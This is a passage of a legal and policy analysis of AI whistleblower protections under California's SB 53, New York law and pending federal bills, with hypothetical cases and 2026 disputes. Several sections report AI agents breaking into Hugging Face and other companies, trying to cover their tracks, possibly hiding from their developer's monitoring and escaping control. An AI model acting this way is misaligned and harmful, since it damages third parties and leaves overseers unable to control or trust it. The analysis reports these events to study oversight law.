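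If the engineer can't point to a violation, he might still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Luskin thinks this older claim already gives AI employees in California significant rights. The company would argue that the legislature chose to protect only covered employees, and the engineer could respond that SB 53 expressly preserves rights under existing law. A judge would have to decide whether firing him violates a public policy that the legislature enacted for covered employees. He has an argument, but his chances look worse than Luskin suggests.

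The contract red-teamer reproduced the test from home and reported it to the attorney general, and the company ended her contract. Neither Section 1107.1 nor Section 1102.5 protects an independent contractor. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers some contractors anyway. It would be hard to argue that the law covers contractors in general, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that they were removed from the bill. She would do better to claim that she was really an employee. California's Labor Code presumes that most paid workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, though the code has many exceptions. A court would look at how much the company controlled her work and whether she had her own business.

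Her position changes if she is an employee of a testing firm. The firm isn't a frontier developer, so Section 1107.1 doesn't apply to it. But Section 1102.5 protects employees in any industry, and it isn't limited to violations by their own employer. If she told the attorney general that the developer had broken its framework, her firm probably couldn't lawfully dismiss her to please the client. The developer could still stop using the firm, and no provision in SB 53 would prevent that.

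A safety researcher left the company a month before the release and signed a confidentiality agreement on his last day. He later wrote to the attorney general about the test, and the company excluded him from its next share sale. He has a good argument that the company can't enforce the agreement against his report, because he was a covered employee when he signed it. His exclusion from the share sale is harder to challenge, because section 1107.1 bars retaliation against a "covered employee" and the company will say that he no longer was one. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether blocking a share sale counts as retaliation. If a court decided either point against him, companies could still use shares to punish former staff who report dangers, as OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit papers. New York's general statute avoids the first problem by covering former employees, as would the federal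 bill that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes.

The last of the five, another safety evaluator, emailed her manager about the test. When he did nothing, she gave the results to a journalist, and the company fired her. Neither California section protects what she told the journalist, even if the danger was imminent. The company may also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

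Her email to the manager is still protected, so she could argue that the company really dismissed her for sending it. If she shows that the email contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the leak alone. It could probably do so if it had dismissed other people for similar leaks. She would have a better chance if it had tolerated leaks that made its products look good.

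The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted the law to protect employees who go to the public when the hotline fails them, when the danger is very urgent, or when they fear that the company will destroy evidence. It cited the EU's whistleblower directive as a precedent. Publication doesn't always help attackers, because a journalist could report that the model had failed the test without explaining how to reproduce the failure. Whether California protects a report depends on who receives it, so the evaluator gains no protection by being careful about what she reveals to the press.

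### The letter's four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to commit voluntarily to four principles. SB 53 improves on this considerably by giving some employees rights they can enforce in court. It also addresses the signatories' complaint that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, at least for covered employees who report catastrophic dangers. It does less well when measured against the four principles.

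| What the letter asked for | Result under SB 53 | Provision that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no interference with vested benefits because of it | Partly met | Section 1107.1(a) bars contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the listed recipients. It doesn't bar contracts against public criticism, and it doesn't mention shares. |
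| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met | Section 1107.1(e) requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel and to share reports with directors. The channel doesn't reach regulators or an independent organisation. |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation | Partly met | Section 1107.1(a) protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities. It leaves out the public and independent organisations. |
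| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes fail | Unmet | Section 1107.1(a) makes no exception to its list of recipients, even as a last resort. |

The first principle is rated "partly" met because companies can no longer enforce silencing clauses against a covered employee who reports a qualifying danger to the government. A strict reader could mark it as unmet, since a company can still forbid nearly all public criticism.

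On the second principle, SB 53 also omits the word "verifiably". A company must let employees report anonymously, but it doesn't have to let anyone verify that it can't identify them.

SB 53 goes further than the letter on trade secrets. The letter's third principle would let employees raise concerns only if they appropriately protected trade secrets, while Section 1107.1 has no such condition.

In the letter's fourth principle, the signatories agreed to raise concerns privately first only if the anonymous process also reached regulators and an independent organisation. SB 53's channel reaches neither, so by the letter's standard a Californian employee may still go straight to the public, but SB 53 would not protect her job if she did.

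## What has happened since the protections took effect?

SB 53's employee protections took effect in January 2026, but by mid-November no public lawsuit, Labor Commissioner decision or attorney general action appeared to have relied on Section 1107.1. Several events that year could have led to one. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, an Anthropic researcher issued a public warning on leaving the company, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers who say it was punishing them for being outspoken or working with outsiders.

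### Which companies the law covers now

SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers. LawAI's January list, which named only OpenAI and xAI, is almost certainly too short by now. In October 2025, Greenberg Traurig expected technical progress to push many models over the computing threshold. Anthropic, Google and Meta have probably crossed it, since they build models to compete with OpenAI's, though efficient training could have kept them below it. All three earn far more than $500 million a year, so if they are frontier developers, they count as large ones.

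xAI's position has probably changed too. LawAI did not list it as a large frontier developer in January, but the rocket company SpaceX is now its parent, and the revenue test counts affiliates. If xAI now exceeds the threshold, it must give its covered employees an anonymous reporting channel.

### What the companies have published

A large frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't have to tell the public how its reporting channel works. Outsiders can therefore compare only what companies choose to disclose.

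OpenAI has published a Raising Concerns Policy, and the handbook rule it described to senators in 2024 is broader than SB 53 because it lets staff, not just covered employees, go to any government agency. But OpenAI's descriptions of the handbook and its anonymous Integrity Line predate the law, so they can't show whether the company now sends monthly updates to people who use the line or quarterly reports to its directors.

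Anthropic has dropped its non-disparagement terms, although SB 53 did not require it to. Google, Meta and xAI are harder to judge from outside, because a company could comply fully without publishing anything about its reporting channel. Employees who can't tell whether their company's channel meets the law can find free legal help through the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders not to wait for a crisis.

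### One lawsuit, under older law

The closest thing to a test case is a lawsuit about events that began before SB 53 took effect. Devin Kim, an early xAI employee, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by BAM Law, a firm that represents employees. Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that its chatbot, Grok, lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and weapons-related outputs. He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his findings, and that he lost equity as a result.

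Section 1107.1 did not exist when xAI dismissed Kim, so he has to rely on older law. Under Section 1102.5, he will probably need to show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking a law, even if he reported a danger to the public. BAM Law describes the section as protecting reports of threats to public health or safety, which overstates its coverage of public dangers.

SB 53 might not have helped Kim much even if xAI had dismissed him a year later. The law doesn't count discrimination or misinformation as catastrophic risks. His warning about weapons could qualify if Grok gave expert-level help that wasn't publicly available. But he led work on research tools, so xAI could argue that he wasn't responsible for managing such risks, even if he often raised them.

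### Why the silence is hard to read

Reports from covered employees to California's attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and the first official figures are not due until 2027. Reports inside a company leave no public record. An employee who suffers retaliation may settle privately or have to take her claim to an arbitrator. She normally has a year to complain to the Labor Commissioner, so anyone dismissed since SB 53 took effect could still have filed a complaint in November 2026. There is even less evidence from the other two states, since Connecticut's ban on retaliation began only in October and Illinois's law has not taken effect.

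An absence of lawsuits could also mean that companies are obeying the law, or that employees are too frightened to use it. The attorney general's first report may show how many covered employees came forward, but it won't show how many decided not to.

In February 2026, a watchdog publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53's transparency rules by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Because the accusation came from outside the company, it provides little evidence about whether insiders feel protected.

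### The break-ins of July 2026

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the disclosures that followed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

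In these accounts, a victim and the companies themselves provided the information. Lau and colleagues do not mention a protected report by an employee. In Anthropic's case, someone at the testing partner might have been well placed to notice the open connection, but SB 53 doesn't cover a partner's staff.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and none of the accounts mentions any. The attack might instead count as a model deceiving its developer. The agents tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story. OpenAI had to report the incident if the agents were hiding from its own monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't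 find out whether OpenAI reported it.

The best test of the employee protections came months before the attack, when two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Twenty House Democrats described the warning in a letter to Sam Altman. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that the executives had responded that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter.

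If the two gave their warning in 2026, they gave it to a recipient listed in Section 1107.1, since executives would normally have authority over them. It is less clear that they reported a qualifying danger, because they would probably have needed reason to expect something much worse than a break-in at one software company. Constantin doesn't report that OpenAI punished either of them. SB 53 could have protected their jobs, but it did not require the executives to act on the warning.

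### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, while it assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

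The state's two claims rest on older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because neither requires a catastrophic risk, though his office doesn't appear to have explained the choice.

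OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed attacks. The state had also served subpoenas, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering them with little more than public information and redacted messages. The complaint's introduction quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but doesn't describe their warning as a report to the state. An employee may still have helped the investigation in confidence, but no published account says so, and it can't be inferred from the suit coming less than a year after SB 53.

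The suit could still help employees if Bonta wins. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the attorney general in spring 2026 that the company's public statements about monitoring were misleading. On Bonta's theory, the engineer would have been reporting a violation of a state statute, the Unfair Competition Law, so Section 1102.5 would protect the report regardless of the engineer's job or how small the danger was.

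### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI and that examined the attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's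 intellectual property.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described. It denies that their safety concerns played any part in the firings, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

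Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Wiblin, who is critical of OpenAI, thinks its reasons looked like a pretext, partly because it gave each researcher a different one. But he also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation, which fits OpenAI's account better. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that "mishandling information" could describe anything from a trivial lapse to serious misconduct.

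None of these accounts reports a legal claim. If the researchers brought one under Section 1107.1, they could easily show that OpenAI is a frontier developer, and their duties suggest that they were covered employees. The statute would not protect their conversations with METR and Redwood, because neither organisation is on its list of recipients. Their best argument would rest on warnings they gave their own managers.

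Korbak, for example, would have to show that he reasonably believed the loss of monitoring posed a specific and substantial danger, perhaps because a model could escape OpenAI's control unnoticed. A warning about one named model would help his case more than a general worry about the direction of research. If he also showed that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The phone records and the written policy might be enough to meet that burden, which would be harder for an employer that gave its reasons only orally.

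Safety staff increasingly work with outside evaluators, and an employee may not know when a normal conversation becomes a leak. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policies had settled this before the dispute. In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with these outside groups. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If that promise covered sharing with outside safety groups, it would go further than SB 53. The Democrats asked for answers by 13 November, including on whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

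### Jacob Coxon's public warning

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, backed him on X and wrote that "AI could kill all humans", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

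Section 1107.1 would not have protected either statement, since it doesn't cover speech to the public. Coxon needed protection less because he was leaving anyway. Hubinger took more of a risk, although The Korea Times doesn't report that Anthropic punished him. A broad warning about human extinction might not be protected even in a letter to the attorney general. The writer would need to connect it to something Anthropic was doing and explain why the danger was specific and substantial.

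Within days of the public warning, members of Congress from both parties were calling for new rules, including some who rarely took part in debates about AI. A confidential report to the attorney general could not have had that effect, though it might have been a better way to get a particular model investigated.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 other employees at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter saying that society might need a way to gain time to deal with AI's risks. Only thirteen people had signed the "right to warn" letter two years earlier. The new protections probably don't explain the difference, because they don't cover public letters. The 2026 letter was also safer to sign, because it didn't accuse employers of silencing their staff.

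### New York asks insiders to come forward

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send her office confidential complaints through a secure website. Mondaq carries a law firm's summary of the laws she said she could use:

- the RAISE Act, once it takes effect in January 2027
- the SHIELD Act, a New York law that requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect personal data
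- the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking and other unauthorised access to computers
- her office's general power to bring civil cases over violations of law

The hacking statute clearly fits the events of July. An employee who knew that her company's agents had entered another firm's systems could give James evidence of a possible violation without having to predict a catastrophe. The SHIELD Act would matter if the agents had reached New Yorkers' personal data because of a company's poor security.

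James invited reports of unsafe conduct as well as illegal conduct, but the laws on her list mostly let her act against violations. Before 2027, she may be able to do little about a model that is dangerous but lawful. Her request also gives workers no new protection from their employers. They still depend on Section 740, so a worker who reported through the website without first telling a supervisor could lose that protection.

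The law firm expects more whistleblowing as a result, from contractors and former staff as well as employees. It advises companies to review their internal channels and train managers not to retaliate. The firm sells such advice, so it has some reason to predict demand for it. But if companies follow the advice, James's request could improve conditions even for employees who never contact her.

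## Would a federal law strengthen the state protections or replace them?

The answer depends on which bill Congress passes. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees new rights in addition to those under state law. Three proposals for national AI safety rules would displace parts of the state frontier laws, and some of these proposals might also displace the whistleblower protections. By the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the four.

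### What Grassley's bill would protect

Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, and it defines an "employer" as almost anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work. As written, it would cover a hospital that uses AI, although legal summaries usually describe it as a law for AI companies.

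These people could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

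The first category fits what William Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI's internal security. He wouldn't have needed to show that a theft could hurt anyone. The second category has no minimum number of victims, so an employee who foresaw a serious attack on one company's systems would be more likely to be protected than under SB 53.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose a danger, but its second category refers to a *failure to respond* to one. If an evaluator emails her manager an hour after a bad test, the company hasn't yet had time to respond, so it could argue that her email isn't protected. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would penalize the employees who speak up fastest. SB 53 avoids the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

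The employee needs a reasonable belief, as in California. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says good faith is enough, but the bill is stricter than that. Reports may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who the employee reasonably believes can deal with the problem. Journalists and outside safety organisations aren't on the list.

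### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The option to sue could matter a great deal, because the department spent nearly four years on John Barnett's complaint against Boeing.

Under the bill, a whistleblower must file a complaint with the Labor Department before she can sue. The complaint follows the procedure in the federal aviation whistleblower statute, and federal laws of this kind typically allow between 30 and 180 days to file one. Legal 500 reports that whistleblowers have six years to file a claim, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit, as do a three-year limit that runs from when the employee learned the key facts and an outer limit of ten years. An employee who relied on the six-year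 figure and waited a year to complain could lose her claim before she reached a court.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53's employee section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger counts | A failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a lapse that exposes advanced AI to theft | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
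| Violations of law | Federal law connected with AI | SB 53's transparency rules |
| Outside recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress | State attorney general, federal authorities |
| First step | Labor Department, then court after 180 days | Court |
| What she can win | Her job back, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs | Injunction and attorney's fees; damages depend on other laws |
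| Silencing agreements | Cannot waive her rights | Companies may not make or enforce them against protected reports |
| Forced arbitration | Barred | Allowed |
| Anonymous channel | No | Large frontier developers only |

The federal bill's double back pay and ban on forced arbitration would fix two of the worst faults in SB 53's remedies. The bill also covers discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which gives a former researcher a good argument if his old company excludes him from a share sale because of his report. All five people in the earlier example who knew about the hospital test would have a plausible claim if punished for reporting to a manager or a government body, but not if punished for giving the results to a journalist.

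SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill on contracts in one respect. The federal bill stops an agreement from taking away an employee's rights, but it doesn't forbid a company from asking her to sign an intimidating one. Such an agreement may keep her quiet even if it is unenforceable. The bill also doesn't require companies to tell employees about their rights.

The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which may not include some reports that disclose trade secrets. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that the immunity doesn't cover reports about a failure to respond to a danger, because such a failure isn't a violation of law merely because the bill labels it an "AI violation".

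The bill has no clause displacing state law. Federal statutes without one normally leave state law in force unless the two conflict, so a covered employee in California could probably use both the federal and state protections.

### Eighteen months without a vote

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to Grassley's office. A year after the bill's introduction, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the last action. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House version, H.R. 3460. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) describes both bills.

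In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley's original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by adding them.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote. Any senator can block such an attempt (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). Legal 500 still described the whistleblower bill as pending on 5 November, so the attempt apparently failed. No public account seems to identify who objected, or why.

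Another failed attempt that week is easy to confuse with Grassley's. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. That objection is not evidence of opposition to Grassley's bill. Even an objection to Grassley's bill would show only that one senator was unwilling to let it through that day.

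The bill has only until this Congress ends in January 2027 to become law. After that, Grassley or an ally would have to reintroduce it, and a committee would start from the beginning. The defence amendment would also expire unless negotiators put it in the final defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold the new Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by a wide margin. Grassley will be in the minority, but his bill has had Democratic cosponsors since it was introduced, so the change may not hurt its chances.

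### Three proposals that would displace state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House returned to preemption in March 2026 with a framework that would displace state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" but spare laws of general applicability (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

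Section 1102.5 and New York's Section 740 apply to every industry, so they would almost certainly qualify for that exception. SB 53's employee section applies only to frontier developers, so its protections, which advocates spent two years winning, are more exposed to preemption than the older statutes they were meant to improve on.

**The Great American AI Act.** Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It includes whistleblower protections for AI employees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also displace, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). States would keep their general laws and their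 authority over models after deployment.

It is uncertain whether SB 53's employee section would survive this wording. A company could argue that the section regulates development because it binds only those who train very large models. A dismissed employee could answer that it governs how an employer treats its staff and has no effect on how anyone builds a model. Her reading seems better, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered why the company dismissed her.

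The sponsors later split their draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

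It is unclear whether the whistleblower protections moved into the FRONTIER Act when the sponsors divided the draft. Neither WLRN nor Saxena mentions any, but short summaries often omit such sections. The list from Trahan's office omits Connecticut, whose frontier section consists almost entirely of employee protections. The office may not regard these as frontier safety law, or it may have just named the best-known states.

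Trahan has since begun to rework the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would displace only less stringent state AI laws and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would be much safer for state protections, but "less stringent" is hard to apply to them. If a federal section covered contractors but lacked California's burden of proof, which favours whistleblowers, each law would be stricter on one point. A court would have to decide whether to compare whole sections or single provisions.

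Anthropic has shared its own bill privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the bill would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Employee protections aren't among those subjects, which suggests that the states' whistleblower protections might stand, though the summary doesn't address the question directly.

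The draft would also help outside evaluators in a way that no whistleblower section does, by requiring those registered with the Commerce Department to report certain kinds of imminent risk within 72 hours. A legal duty to report would put them in a stronger position than a right alone, because a developer could hardly blame them for obeying the law.

### When the duty goes but the ban on retaliation stays

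A federal law could reduce what employees can safely report even if it left every state whistleblower section in place. For example, a software engineer in California might work for a large frontier developer and have no safety duties. Her company's published framework promises a certain test before each release, but her managers skip it.

At present she can report the skipped test to the attorney general as a violation of SB 53, and Section 1102.5 protects her.

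If Congress displaced the state duty to publish and follow a framework without replacing it, Section 1102.5 would still forbid the company to punish an employee for reporting a violation, but skipping a test the framework required would no longer be a violation. An employee who reported the skipped test might still be protected for a while if she reasonably believed that the old duty applied, but that belief would be hard to defend once her company had told staff about the change.

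Her other options are weak. SB 53's protection for reports of danger applies only to covered employees, and she isn't one. Grassley's bill would cover her, but she would need reason to believe that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A skipped test is rarely enough, because nobody knows what it would have found.

A safety evaluator at the same company would lose less. If SB 53's employee section survived, she could still report a danger, but she would lose the simpler claim that the company had violated its framework, which is her clearest route to damages. She would lose even less in New York, because Section 740 lets any employee report a danger.

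The result changes if Congress replaces the state duty with a federal one. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal statutes, so the engineer could report the skipped test much as before. Under Grassley's bill, the breach would also be an AI violation, and she could claim double back pay. The Great American AI Act draft comes close to replacing the duty in this way, because it would require large developers to publish safety plans and would fine those that fail to comply.

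Gaps would remain even then. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft's binding duties fall on large frontier developers, whereas some of SB 53's duties, such as reporting incidents, also apply to smaller ones. If Congress displaced the state rules for every company but replaced them only for the largest, employees of smaller companies would have fewer violations to report. The federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

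In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill as a national minimum but warned that it "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws". They are right that a ban on retaliation is more useful when companies have legal duties to violate. But Grassley's bill counts only violations of federal law as AI violations, so a breach of SB 53 wouldn't qualify even if SB 53 stayed in force. Employees who reported one would need the state whistleblower laws.

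### One standard or many

Supporters of preemption mostly cite competition and cost. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against letting "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" put the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. This is a weak argument for overriding employee protections, because only three states have enacted them for frontier developers, in very similar words. Large employers also already deal with different employment laws in every state where they hire.

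The benefit to employees is a better justification for national rules. An employee's rights now depend on where she works, and a researcher in Texas may have far fewer than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. The federal government could also do more in response to her warning. California's attorney general has no clear power over a dangerous but legal model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a company's work in an emergency.

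However, those are reasons to add a federal law, which Congress can do without removing state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes this position. He endorsed Grassley's bill in a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025) and opposed the preemption in the June draft, calling state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, also objected to restricting what states can do.

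Congress's record supports keeping the state protections. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties but has been pending since May 2025 without a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators negotiating a broader safety bill had reached a standstill. If Congress replaced the state protections with a flawed federal law, employees might wait years for a correction. California, by contrast, wrote, vetoed, rewrote and enacted its protections in under twenty months.

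Relying on state law also has a drawback, because three states have adopted the narrow definition of a covered employee and others may copy it. Grassley's bill would give contractors and ordinary engineers a right to report danger, which none of those three states' employee sections gives them. The safest approach would be for Congress to pass the bill separately from any preemption law, or to specify in any preemption clause that state whistleblower laws remain in force, including those written for a single industry.
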